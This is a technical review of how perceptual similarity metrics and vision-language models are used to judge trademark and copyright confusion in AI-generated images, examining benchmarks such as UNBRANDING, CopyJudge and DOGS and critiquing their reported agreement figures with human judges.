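The DreamSim paper tested what affects the metric's scores by altering the images. Replacing the foreground with noise changed the metric's choices more than replacing the background did, and flipping the reference image had little effect. DreamSim was also more sensitive to colour than CLIP-style networks were.

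CLIP learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. The *CLIP cosine similarity* of two images compares their embeddings and mostly reflects what the images show. When Fu and colleagues used an open version of CLIP to search a collection for the pictures closest to a given one, it tended to return things of the same kind, even when they looked quite different. A photograph and a sketch of a bottle could therefore get a high score.

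*Copy-detection embeddings* help find edited copies of an image. *AMCR* describes one such system, SSCD, whose embeddings stay nearly the same when someone transforms a picture. SSCD would suit the near-copy of an obscure photographer's harbour photograph, where the question is whether one picture derives from another. It is less suited to a character the generator has drawn in a new scene, because there may be no single original to match.

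### Newer metrics that name an aspect

Zhang, Isola and colleagues recognised that similarity depends on which attribute matters, a problem that affects every metric with a single score. For example, a red circle is more like a red square if colour matters, but more like a blue circle if shape does.

Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, dealt with this by specifying which aspect of similarity to judge. They showed people three generated pictures and asked which was the odd one out for a specific property, such as "cat pose" or "lighting". They used more than a million votes on about 24,000 sets of pictures to fine-tune a vision-language model. The resulting metric, TPIPS, scores how similar two images are in whatever aspect the user types in.

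| Judge | Agreement with a person's choice of odd one out |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model | 58.4% |
| TPIPS | About 64.7% |
| Another person | 67.5% |

LPIPS and DreamSim were bound to do badly here because they give the same result whatever the aspect. TPIPS had also been trained on similar pictures, so Wang and colleagues ran another test with pictures from 17 image-editing and 3D programs not used in training. TPIPS came within 10.0 points of the human figure, while the best existing system was 15.8 points short. This is good evidence that naming the aspect helps, though TPIPS doesn't fully separate one aspect from another. In one example where the aspect was the number of objects, it still rated a pair of ducks as closer to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things.

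Other new metrics specialise in a type of image or task. *CLPIPS* (2026) retrains LPIPS on people's own rankings of generated images, because general metrics still don't match people's judgments closely enough for a particular task or user. *AlignFace* (2026) learns from forced choices about faces. Selected facial attributes affected its scores much as they affected human judgments, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but these figures don't measure how often it agrees with people about individual faces.

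### The argument for using a metric as a filter

None of these metrics learned from people's answers about who made or sponsored something. To use one as a filter for confusion, an operator needs an argument such as this:

1. Confusing outputs look similar to the original.
2. The metric ranks pairs of images by similarity as people do.
3. One threshold works for all marks.
4. Therefore, a filter that flags every output above the threshold will catch the confusing ones.

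*AMCR* applies the same reasoning to copyright in its infringement threshold. The reasoning is appealing because each step is roughly true in easy cases. For example, a generated can with a perfect Coca-Cola logo looks like a real can, any decent metric will score the pair highly, and many people will think that Coca-Cola was involved.

Even if all three premises were true, the filter could still flag many harmless pictures, because pictures can look similar without confusing anyone. Two plain green wine bottles from different makers can look almost identical, but no sensible shopper would conclude that one company made both wines. Shoppers know that many wineries use the same kind of bottle, and this knowledge isn't in the pixels. A filter that compares pictures with a photograph of one winery's bottle would flag nearly every picture of wine.

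*CopyJudge* (2025) addresses the copyright version of this problem by removing unprotected elements, such as functional features, before comparing what remains. It does this with several vision-language models, partly because simple distance metrics didn't always match human judgments of infringement. A trademark filter could similarly ignore the standard bottle and compare only the label. But someone would first have to decide which features identify the maker, and these can include the bottle's shape, as with Coca-Cola's curved bottle.

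The first premise, that confusing outputs look similar to the original, also has exceptions. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector* (Katyal and Kesari, 2020) quotes the American trademark statute, which bars registering a mark that so resembles an earlier one that it is likely to cause confusion "when used on or in connection with the goods of the applicant". The same logo might therefore confuse people on a soft drink but not on a tractor.

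A small logo can also confuse people even when the overall pictures are very different. *AMCR* points out that averaging a metric over an entire image dilutes similarity to a logo. Suppose a logo covers 2 percent of a street scene and matches the reference perfectly, while the average distance over the rest of the picture is 0.50. The overall distance is 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49, barely lower than without the logo. Cropping the picture to the logo would solve this, but the filter would have to find the logo first.

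### A new pose and a distorted mark

The evidence that metrics rank pairs as people do comes from asking people which picture looks more similar to a reference, not which shows the same character. Suppose the reference shows Mario standing and facing the viewer. One generated picture shows him from behind in mid-jump, and another shows an unknown plumber standing in the same position against the same background as in the reference. Many people would say that the plumber's picture is more similar overall, and a good metric should rank it higher too, even though only the first picture shows Mario.

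LPIPS would do especially badly on the jump because it compares the same grid position in both images, so it would compare his cap with empty sky. DreamSim should do better because it compares embeddings of whole images. But its training increased its agreement with people on small visual distortions and decreased it on a dataset of judgments about which categories of object belong together. Fu and colleagues conclude that people making quick judgments pay more attention to appearance than to category. Recognising a character in a new pose is probably closer to the category task, so training a metric on quick judgments of appearance could make it worse at finding characters.

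TPIPS might be able to compare character identity, since a user could type "character identity" as the aspect. Its training covered mainly visible properties such as pose, colour and lighting, so someone would need to test whether it works for identity. Even a perfect identity score would measure something close to recognition rather than confusion.

*A Large-scale Dataset and Benchmark for Similar Trademark Retrieval* (Tursun, Aker and Kalkan, 2017) tested methods for finding similar logos in a collection of 923,343 trademarks. The test set had 417 logos in 35 groups of similar logos. Reversing the contrast, so that a black logo on white became white on black, severely affected the search methods, as did irrelevant text in the logo. People can usually see at once that a reversed logo is the same design.

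Those methods are old, and modern embeddings probably handle reversed contrast better. Tursun and colleagues also distinguish *matching* from similarity, and that distinction still holds. Matching programs look for the same details in two images, but two trademarks can seem similar without sharing any exact detail. A matching program could therefore miss a distorted mark such as the misspelled Getty watermark.

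### One threshold for every mark

A single threshold makes sense only if a distance of 0.2 means the same thing for every reference image. *FoMo* (2026) tests a similar assumption. It creates a variant of a reference picture by following the same generation path up to a chosen step and then diverging, and it uses that step as a measure of how different the two pictures will look. People saw two pairs of pictures with different references and judged which pair contained the more similar pictures. Their answers matched the order predicted by the steps, except when the steps were very close.

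The test also ran existing perceptual metrics, in place of people, on 20,000 pairs. When the steps differed by more than 20, the metrics agreed with the predicted order more than 99.4 percent of the time. This supports the idea that similarity is comparable across references, at least for pictures made this way and when the differences are large.

However, images with the same similarity score can differ in how often people recognise or confuse them. For example, a generated label resembling Coca-Cola's and another resembling a small local brewery's might both score 0.80, but perhaps 60 percent of viewers would name Coca-Cola and only 1 percent would name the brewery. A threshold of 0.80 would be reasonable for Coca-Cola, but most of the flags for the brewery would be pointless if the purpose is to predict recognition. Lowering the threshold might help with famous brands, which people can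 recognise from a few cues, but it would flag even more images for obscure ones.

Fame doesn't always increase confusion, though. People who know a logo well may be better at noticing that a copy is wrong, so recognition could rise while confusion falls. For copyright, the brewery's label deserves the same protection as Coca-Cola's, because copying an obscure picture can still infringe. So an operator needs different thresholds for different harms as well as for different marks.

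### Subtracting the similarity to another brand

Two logos can have a high CLIP similarity simply because both are logos. Zou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DOGS*, correct for this with a measure called *leakage lift*:

leakage lift = similarity to the target brand's logo − similarity to a randomly chosen other brand's logo.

If a generated logo has a CLIP similarity of 0.70 to the target and 0.58 to the other brand, the lift is the difference, 0.12. A generic logo should be about equally similar to both, so its lift should be near zero. This is like subtracting a control group's result in a survey.

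The researchers used leakage lift to test DOGS, their system for writing logo prompts. DOGS breaks a user's request into design choices such as subject, layout and colour, and fills in the missing ones. Its vocabulary contains no trademark names, so it drops any that the user types. Training also rewards designs that look different from a collection of 61,263 existing logos.

The evaluation used 100 brands that were not in the training data, with three prompts for each. One prompt named the brand, another described the company without naming it, and the third gave only visual details of the logo. Each method made one image per prompt with each of two image generators, so every figure below is an average over 100 images.

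| Prompts | Generator | Brand named | Company described | Design described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SDXL-Lightning | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Original | FLUX.1-schnell | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Rewritten by DOGS | SDXL-Lightning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by DOGS | FLUX.1-schnell | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Naming the brand produced by far the most leakage, and DOGS removed most of it. The company descriptions are more relevant to unrequested content. With the original prompts, they had a small lift of 0.04 or 0.08, so the generators drew logos slightly closer to the real one than chance would suggest, even without the name. For design descriptions on SDXL-Lightning, a combination of two other rewriting programs scored 0.01, which was lower than DOGS.

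An average lift of 0.02 doesn't rule out serious failures, since 95 logos with no lift and five near-copies with a lift of 0.40 would have the same average. Zou and colleagues write that the remaining leakage is far below any infringement threshold, but they don't give one, and no court has set one for CLIP scores. They also used no human judges in this test. DOGS learned to avoid CLIP similarity to existing logos, and the test measured that same similarity, so people might still see resemblances that the scores don't capture.

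Leakage lift could help with the generic bottles if the operator chose the comparison brand carefully. A plain cola bottle might have a similarity of 0.80 to Coca-Cola's bottle and 0.79 to another cola's, which gives a lift of only 0.01. But if the comparison brand were chosen at random and happened to be a bank with a similarity of 0.45, the lift would be 0.35, and the filter would wrongly flag the picture. Averaging over several brands from the same product category would be much safer.

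Filtering is also harder than the DOGS test, in which the researchers already knew the target. A filter for unrequested logos would have to calculate the lift for every brand on its list. With thousands of brands, even an original design would have a high lift for one of them by chance, so the threshold would have to rise as the list grew.

### Comparing groups of works

Another fix is to compare groups of images rather than single pairs. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a court cannot tell from one pair's score whether the resemblance is unusual, and that a generator can make so many images that a few chosen pairs reveal little about it. They propose a statistical test of whether two collections, such as a generator's images and human artists' images, come from the same distribution.

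The test uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), calculated from the images' embeddings. A common form is

MMD² = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

If the average similarity is 0.8 within the first group, 0.7 within the second and 0.6 between them, then MMD² = 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3. To find out whether 0.3 is surprisingly large, a computer repeatedly shuffles the images between the groups and recalculates the result. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles that produce a result at least as large as the real one. With five images in each group, there are 252 ways to divide them, and swapping the groups doesn't change the MMD, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Ten images can therefore give strong evidence of a difference if the difference is large enough.

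Mukherjee and Chang tried the method on handwritten digits, patent abstracts and AI-generated art. It often needed only 5 to 10 images or 7 to 20 texts per group. It separated AI art from human art even though people in earlier research could barely tell them apart. Mukherjee and Chang take this as evidence that generators don't merely reproduce their training data.

The conclusion is reasonable for a generator's typical output, but it doesn't help much with rare copies. Suppose one picture in 100 contains Mario and the other 99 are original. The collection as a whole would probably differ from Nintendo's artwork, so the test could give a very low p-value despite the Mario picture. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a model may occasionally reproduce memorised material. They also leave the choice of comparison group to legal argument, and this choice can decide the result.

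The method is therefore better for auditing a generator than for filtering its individual outputs. For example, an auditor could generate 20 pictures of "a bottle of cola" and compare them with 20 photographs of Coca-Cola and 20 of less famous colas. If the generated pictures differed clearly from the less famous colas but not from Coca-Cola, the auditor would have reason to investigate. With so few pictures, though, the method could miss a real difference.

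### Metrics and surveys compared

| | Perceptual metric | Confusion survey |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How alike do two images look? | Who made or approved this, or has a connection with it? |
| Context | Only the two images | Can include the shelf, web page or advertisement |
| Whose judgment | The workers who provided the training data | Potential customers |
| Cost | High for training data, then very low per pair | New respondents for each picture |
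| Speed | Usually less than a second | Often days or weeks |
| Reproducibility | Same score from the same software and files | Varies with the respondents, wording and control |

Speed is the strongest reason to use a metric. Tursun and colleagues estimate that an expert needs three or four days to compare one trademark with about a million others by eye. A program can calculate the trademarks' embeddings in advance and then quickly compare a new logo with all of them. TPIPS requires substantially more computation than LPIPS or DreamSim, and its fast version needs a separate set of embeddings for every aspect.

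A metric can match an output only to the originals it has been given, whereas respondents to a survey in the Eveready format can name any brand that comes to mind, including one the researcher hadn't thought of.

Metrics have the advantage of being reproducible, but a reproducible score can be consistently wrong. Two metrics can also disagree about the same pair, so an expert in a lawsuit could choose whichever one favours the client, much as a survey expert could choose favourable wording. The people whose judgments were used to train a metric may also be the wrong people to ask. Wang and colleagues say their annotators don't represent all viewers, whereas a court expects a survey to question likely buyers.

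*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* uses human evaluators instead of LPIPS or pixel distance because a human judge decides infringement in court, but it acknowledges that this doesn't scale to large sets of images. An operator could combine the two approaches by using a metric to sort pictures into bands of similarity, then surveying people about a random sample of pictures from each band, including the lowest. If net confusion rose steadily with similarity for a particular brand, the metric would be a useful guide to confusion about that brand's pictures. If it didn't, a more accurate similarity metric probably wouldn't help.

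### AI in trademark offices

Trademark examiners face a related problem when they decide whether a new mark is too close to an existing one. The International Trademark Association (INTA) commissioned FTI Consulting to report on how AI might help them. INTA's *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (2026) states that INTA knew of no trademark office with a fully integrated AI system for this analysis as of April 2026. Katyal and Kesari, however, compared several commercial search engines, many of which already use machine learning to find marks that might conflict with a new one.

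The INTA report examines AI methods alongside the 13 *DuPont factors*, a list from an American decision that examiners use to assess likelihood of confusion. Almost all such frameworks, in the United States and elsewhere, share four elements:

- the similarity of the marks
- the relationship between the goods or services
- the strength of the earlier mark
- the trade channels and how sophisticated the consumers are.

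An examiner weighs these factors together from the viewpoint of an average consumer. A perceptual metric measures only the similarity of the marks, and only in how they look, not in how they sound or what they mean.

INTA favours AI as an assistant to examiners and thinks it is time to consider using it more. It warns about poor data, bias and models whose performance changes over time, and concludes that the analysis depends on context, perception and judgment that AI "cannot fully replicate". Better models may weaken that conclusion, but they would still need evidence about the goods, the buyers and the earlier mark. An examiner gets some of this evidence from the application, which lists the goods. An output filter gets only a picture and a prompt, although its operator could survey in advance how many people recognise each brand on the filter's list, as evidence of each mark's strength.

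## Recognition by vision-language models and agreement with human judges

A perceptual metric can match an output only to the originals in its collection, whereas a vision-language model (VLM) can use what it learned in training to name, for example, the character on a balloon in a picture of a street market. That makes VLMs attractive for finding unrequested content, when nobody knows which brand or character will appear. Before relying on a VLM, an operator needs to know how often its answers match people's, but the most common way of reporting this agreement can make a poor judge look reliable.

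### Accuracy, correlation and kappa

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which a judge gives the same answer as a reference, usually a set of human labels. The same calculation for any two judges gives their *raw agreement*. Suppose a person and a VLM each check 100 images for a brand:

| | VLM flags it | VLM passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person flags it | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Person passes it | 4 | 86 | 90 |
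| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The VLM and the person agree on 92 images, only two more than if the VLM had passed every image.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each judge flagged the same number of images as before but chose them at random. Both judges would then flag an image with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so pₑ = 0.82 and

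κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

The two judges' agreement exceeded chance by a little over half of the maximum possible amount. If each had flagged 50 images and they had still agreed on 92, kappa would be 0.84. Kappa is 0 for the VLM that passes every image.

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For yes-or-no labels, a researcher can code a flag as 1 and a pass as 0. In the example, the correlation is also 0.56, because the two judges flag the same number of images. With graded scores, a constant error does not lower the correlation. A VLM that rated every picture 0.2 higher than people did would correlate perfectly with them, but a filter that applied people's threshold to the VLM's scores would flag too many pictures.

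In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied which cultural values image generators express when a prompt leaves the values open. Raw agreement was misleading for one of their automatic methods, which looked for signs that the people in a picture wanted certainty or were comfortable without it. The method matched the majority judgment of human reviewers in 106 of 120 cases (88.3 percent), but kappa was only 0.20. In 104 of those 106 cases, both had judged the signs absent. The method detected the signs in only two of the 16 cases where reviewers found them.

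### Disagreement among people

Mistakes in human labels limit the score that even a perfect classifier can get. Suppose each labeller is wrong on 10 percent of pictures. A VLM that is always right would match a single labeller 90 percent of the time. A majority vote of three labellers would be wrong on 2.8 percent of pictures if their mistakes were independent (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028), so the perfect VLM would score 97.2 percent against it. A VLM that scored 99 percent against the same majority labels would have to match some of the labellers' mistakes.

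That example assumes a question with a right answer, such as whether a picture contains a genuine logo. When the harm depends on perception, people's reactions are the answer. If 60 percent of viewers recognise a character, no yes-or-no verdict can match more than 60 percent of them. Asking more people gives a better estimate of that percentage but doesn't raise the limit.

Reporting human agreement beside the model's helps to separate a weak model from an unclear question. When Lyu and colleagues asked whether pictures expressed individualism or collectivism, pairs of reviewers had a kappa of 0.54, and the better of the two automatic methods had a kappa of 0.52 with the reviewers' majority vote. Much of the disagreement probably came from the pictures. The comparison slightly favours the method because a majority vote is steadier than one person's answer, so the method's 0.72 against the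 reviewers' 0.57 for achievement and care doesn't prove that it was a better judge. A fairer test would compare the method and a fourth reviewer with the same majority.

### The UNBRANDING benchmark

Malarz and colleagues built the UNBRANDING benchmark to measure how often image generators draw brands and how well existing methods remove them. It covers 12 brands: BMW, Mercedes, Audi, Coca-Cola, Monster, McDonald's, Adidas, Nike, Puma, Apple, Emirates and Singapore Airlines. The 1,759 prompts include about 50 explicit ones per brand, such as "BMW car", and up to 100 implicit ones, such as "German car". GPT-5 wrote the prompts from a template that asks for an object with three particular features in a given setting, light and style.

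The researchers generated a picture from each candidate prompt and had a captioning model describe it. If the caption didn't name the brand, they dropped the prompt. People then reviewed the remaining pictures to remove the captioning model's mistakes. Every prompt in the benchmark had therefore produced its brand at least once. This makes the benchmark suitable for testing brand removal, but not for estimating how often ordinary requests produce brands.

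The VLM Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking labels each picture with one of the 12 brands or "no brand". The *brand presence score* is the share of pictures it labels with the target brand.

| Brand | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puma | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Nike | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coca-Cola | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
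| BMW | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Audi | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Emirates | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Newer models drew more recognisable brands on average, as Chang and colleagues also found for cola logos. The increase was large for sportswear and absent for Audi. Part of the increase may come from clearer drawing. An older model might draw Puma's leaping cat so poorly that the VLM labels it "no brand", although some people would still recognise it. The averages also seem to combine explicit and implicit prompts, so they don't isolate brands that nobody requested.

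### Vision-language models against a trained detector

A benchmark that uses a VLM to take its measurements depends on the VLM being right, so Malarz and colleagues tested ten VLMs against human labels on 1,200 branded pictures and 1,200 pictures from generic prompts. They also trained a conventional alternative, 12 YOLO object detectors, one for each brand. The training data consisted of 4,800 pictures on which people had drawn boxes around logos, brand names and trade dress.

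| Judge | Accuracy | Correlation with human labels | Unbranded pictures given a brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 90.80% | 0.816 | 21.28% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 90.80% | 0.817 | 19.40% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 89.49% | 0.791 | 33.33% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84.01% | 0.690 | 55.64% |
| YOLO detectors | 54.34% | 0.516 | 13.96% |

The VLM figures are for the best of four wordings of the question. All ten VLMs were far more accurate than the detectors, which had the lowest rate of false brands mainly because they found so few brands. At face value, the detectors' figures imply that they were correct on only about 270 of the 1,200 branded pictures. They had done well on held-out pictures from the same collection as their training data, so they had probably overfitted to it. Malarz and colleagues attribute the first VLM's ability to reject false brands to its step-by-step reasoning, but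 a model half its size did just as well without such reasoning.

However, the published figures can't all be right. If the VLM gave a brand to 21.28 percent of the 1,200 unbranded pictures, it made about 255 errors on those pictures alone, but an accuracy of 90.80 percent on all 2,400 pictures allows only about 221 errors in total. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of pictures either. For example, 255 errors in 1,200 would be 21.25 percent and 256 would be 21.33 percent. The researchers may have left out some pictures or calculated the two rates on different sets. An appendix describes the false-brand rate differently, as the share of cases with an incorrect brand label that the picture doesn't support, but this doesn't resolve the conflict.

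If the accuracy figure is correct, the VLM reported a brand in at most 18.4 percent of the unbranded pictures. That would still be a serious problem for a filter. If 500 of 10,000 pictures contained a brand and the VLM flagged 18 percent of the other 9,500, it would raise 1,710 false alarms, more than three for each branded picture.

### BMWs without their badges

The same Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking model named all 99 BMWs both before and after the researchers removed their badges. This is good evidence that a VLM can use trade dress, but weaker evidence about how well the model distinguishes BMW's trade dress from that of other brands.

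The VLM chose from a list that included only three car makers, which is easier than naming a make from memory. Every car in the test was a BMW, so a model that answered "BMW" for any expensive-looking saloon would also have scored 100 percent. A survey expert would add a control, such as the same cars with an invented grille, and subtract the share of those that the VLM still called BMWs. This control is particularly important because the rate of false brands is high elsewhere in the benchmark.

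The researchers didn't ask people to identify the 99 cars. Car enthusiasts would probably answer an open question such as "What make of car is this?" correctly much more often than people who don't drive, and the VLM's perfect score doesn't show how well either group would do.

### Measuring the removal of a brand

An output filter can alter a picture instead of blocking it, and then someone must check both that the brand has gone and that the picture survived. Malarz and colleagues faced the same problem when they tested *unlearning* methods, which change a generator so that it no longer draws a particular brand. They combined two VLM judgments into one score:

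U = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1 − B)

B is the brand presence score after unlearning, and S measures how well the new picture preserves the objects and layout of the old one. Both range from 0 to 1.

The highest U was 67 percent, from a method called UCE on Stable Diffusion XL, but it still left the brand in 32 percent of pictures. Another method removed every brand by ruining every picture, and scored 50 percent. Leaving the pictures unchanged would outscore every method on each of the three generators tested. On Stable Diffusion XL, for example, unchanged pictures should get full marks for preservation, and about 58 percent of them contained the brand, so U would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.42, or 71 percent. The preservation and removal scores are useful separately, but their total is a poor basis for choosing a method.

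### CopyJudge and the debate between models

A VLM that names brands relies on what it learned in training. *CopyJudge* instead gives VLMs two images, the output and the protected original, and imitates the abstraction-filtration-comparison test, which American courts developed for computer programs. Like *AMCR*, it requires someone to supply the original.

1. In *abstraction*, a VLM describes both pictures in words, covering composition, themes, colours, textures and anything distinctive.
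2. In *filtration*, a second VLM removes elements that copyright doesn't protect, such as generic ideas, common patterns, functional features and material in the public domain.
3. In *comparison*, three VLMs each give a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence and a reason. Each then reads the others' answers and may change its own. They stop when their scores are close together or after five rounds, and another VLM gives the final score.

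All the VLMs were GPT-4o. To bring their scores closer to people's, the researchers also gave them three examples for each of the six similarity levels that people had used in an earlier dataset.

The first test consisted of 4,000 pairs of real and generated images from that dataset, D-Rep. People had scored each pair from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as infringement. For the second test, the researchers chose ten cartoon characters and ten artworks and generated pictures of each with three models. For each character or artwork, they picked by hand one infringing and one non-infringing picture from each model, for a total of 120.

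Each cell gives accuracy and then the *F1 score*, both in percent. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

| Method | D-Rep | Characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 27.4 / 42.3 | 51.7 / 67.4 | 50.0 / 66.7 |
| LPIPS | 26.9 / 42.3 | 56.7 / 68.3 | 66.7 / 67.7 |
| SSCD | 43.7 / 44.4 | 58.3 / 70.6 | 90.0 / 90.3 |
| PDF-Emb, trained on D-Rep | 79.9 / 57.1 | 61.7 / 71.6 | 81.7 / 80.7 |
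| *CopyJudge* | 75.7 / 51.0 | 91.7 / 90.9 | 93.3 / 92.9 |

SSCD, the copy-detection embedding, did almost as well as the VLMs on artworks but little better than chance on characters, which often have no single original to match.

*CopyJudge*'s result on D-Rep is less impressive than its accuracy suggests. The figures for pixel distance and LPIPS imply that their best thresholds flagged nearly every pair, and that about 27 percent of the pairs were labeled infringing. A program that flagged nothing would therefore have been right about 73 percent of the time. *CopyJudge*'s accuracy and F1 score imply that it found only about 47 percent of the infringing pairs, and that its kappa with the human labels was about 0.35.

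Kappa was much higher on the characters (0.83) and artworks (0.87). But the researchers picked the examples by hand, which probably left out unclear cases, and they chose each method's threshold to give the best F1 score. Each group also had only 60 pictures, and five errors in 60 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 82 to 96 percent.

The choice of artworks also suggests that the system was detecting recognisable imitations of famous paintings rather than copyright infringement. The ten include the *Mona Lisa*, *The Starry Night* and *The Birth of Venus*, whose copyright, if they ever had any, ended long ago. A filtration step that applied the law should have removed everything in these paintings and left nothing to infringe, yet the system still scored highly.

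In a smaller experiment with 200 D-Rep pairs, the researchers tested what each part of the system contributed. GPT-4o alone had an F1 score of 42.4. Adding only debate raised it to 43.5, adding only abstraction and filtration raised it to 44.8, and adding only the human-scored examples raised it to 48.4. With all three, it reached 51.7. On this measure, the human-scored examples helped more than imitating a court's reasoning.

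In one error, the system gave 4.0 out of 5 to a pair of pictures of colourful streets that people had scored 1. In another, because the pose, clothing and lighting differed, it gave 2.0 to a pair of pictures of the same person that people had scored 5. The researchers count the second case as a failure to recognise a real individual. But copyright protects a photograph, not the identity of the person in it, so the system's score may have been closer to the law than the human score.

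The full process took 88.7 seconds per pair, compared with 12.3 seconds for one GPT-4o call. Even with faster models, an operator would probably use this kind of debate only for pictures that a faster filter had already flagged.

### Pictures that nearly show a famous character

Hand-picked examples can hide a tendency to flag too much. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested for this by including non-infringing images that were deliberately difficult to classify. The researchers collected 200 pictures for each of five characters: Spider-Man, Batman, Iron Man, Superman and Mario. For the infringing pictures, they named or described the character in the prompt. For the others, they used a description with the character's name as a negative prompt, which could produce an armoured hero in Iron Man's colours who didn't look much like him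 overall.

The researchers tested seven VLMs, first with only a question about the picture and then with labelled examples added. Almost all the models found nearly every infringing picture, but their precision was low. The table gives the precision of two of the models, beside the study's reported proportion of infringing pictures for each character.

| Character | Proportion infringing | Claude 3.5, no examples | Claude 3.5, with examples | GPT-4o mini, with examples |
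|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Batman | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Iron Man | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Superman | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Mario | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Claude 3.5 had a recall of 1 in every test. If the proportions are shares of all 200 pictures, its precision without examples was almost exactly what flagging every picture would give, and its kappa would be close to 0. Examples helped, but not much for Iron Man.

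A few entries for other models are impossible on that reading. For Batman, for instance, GPT-4o has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.37, so it would have had to flag about 276 pictures out of 200. Either the study's table contains errors or the proportions mean something else. All seven models show the general pattern of high recall and low precision, so that pattern is more reliable than any single number.

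To investigate the false positives, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for a "plausible reason" why each picture violated the rights in a character. Its answers mentioned golden armour, a moustache, or a muscular build with a cape. The researchers conclude that VLMs focus on particular features and lack a holistic view. The answers are weak evidence for that, because the question assumed a violation and asked for a justification.

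*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* uses human evaluators partly because VLMs give false positives, and says that distance metrics miss some obvious infringements. The models in the 2025 study are well behind those of late 2026, which may be better at rejecting near misses. Only a test with difficult negatives would show whether they are, since a model that flags every man in red overalls would score perfectly on a test set of only real Mario images.

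### PSALM and borderline cases in text

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, apply a similar method to text under European copyright law. Their framework, PSALM, has six evaluators for similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the fictional world. Four more cover parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements of a genre.

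Each evaluator divides its subject into smaller questions. For characters, a language model compares personality, development, relationships, background, behaviour and role in the story. It gives the most weight to distinctive traits and the least to generic roles such as "mentor", then chooses one of five levels, which PSALM converts to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The researchers based the weights on their reading of the law and literary theory and did not calibrate them on decided cases.

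Scharrenberg and Sun tested PSALM on 50 pairs of texts they had written to represent the five levels, with five pairs for each evaluator. The judge, GPT-5-nano, scored each pair five times. For every evaluator, at least 92 percent of the scores were within 0.1 of the intended one. The largest errors came from the evaluators for characters and pastiche, at the second-highest level. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that PSALM is more reliable for very high or very low similarity than for borderline cases. A reliable judge would be most useful to a filter in borderline cases, since cheaper methods can often handle near-copies and unrelated texts.

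Scharrenberg and Sun call these results evidence of stable measurement, not of legal validity. No lawyer or court judged the pairs. When the same people write the prompt and the test, the two can agree and still both differ from what a judge would decide.

Their main experiment shows why the scores need some calibration against unrelated writing. They trained a small language model on excerpts from translated Dutch literature, then used an unlearning method to make it forget some of the works. Exact copies of those works disappeared, so a filter that searched for matching passages would have found nothing, but the average scores for style and voice stayed at roughly 0.25 to 0.35. But before any of this training, the English version of the model averaged 0.30 for style and voice on other works in the collection. A score of 0.3 may therefore reflect the ordinary resemblance between two pieces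 of prose. Scoring each output against several unrelated books would give a baseline to subtract.

### Models that agree with one another

Both the debate in *CopyJudge* and majority votes among VLMs are based on the idea that several judges are more reliable than one. Lyu and colleagues tested this with 60 pairs of images, each made by two generators from the same prompt. Three people and three VLMs judged which image expressed a given value more strongly, or whether the two were about the same. Each VLM saw every pair in both left-right orders, and its answer counted only if it was the same both times.

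| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 54% | 0.30 |
| VLM and VLM | 74% | 0.55 |
| Gemini and the human majority | 50% | 0.30 |
| Muse and the human majority | 37% | 0.14 |
| Luna and the human majority | 37% | 0.12 |
| VLM majority and human majority | 38% | 0.15 |

The VLMs agreed with one another much more than with people. The human majority answered "about the same" for 30 pairs, and the VLM majority for only five. When the human majority preferred an image, the VLM majority chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. The two majorities agreed on about 23 pairs in total, so they both answered "about the same" for only about one pair.

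Combining the VLMs reduced agreement with people, because the two weaker judges could outvote Gemini, which agreed with people most. Voting removes independent mistakes but keeps shared ones. The three copies of GPT-4o in a debate probably share even more mistakes than models from different companies do, so their consensus is little evidence that people would agree with them.

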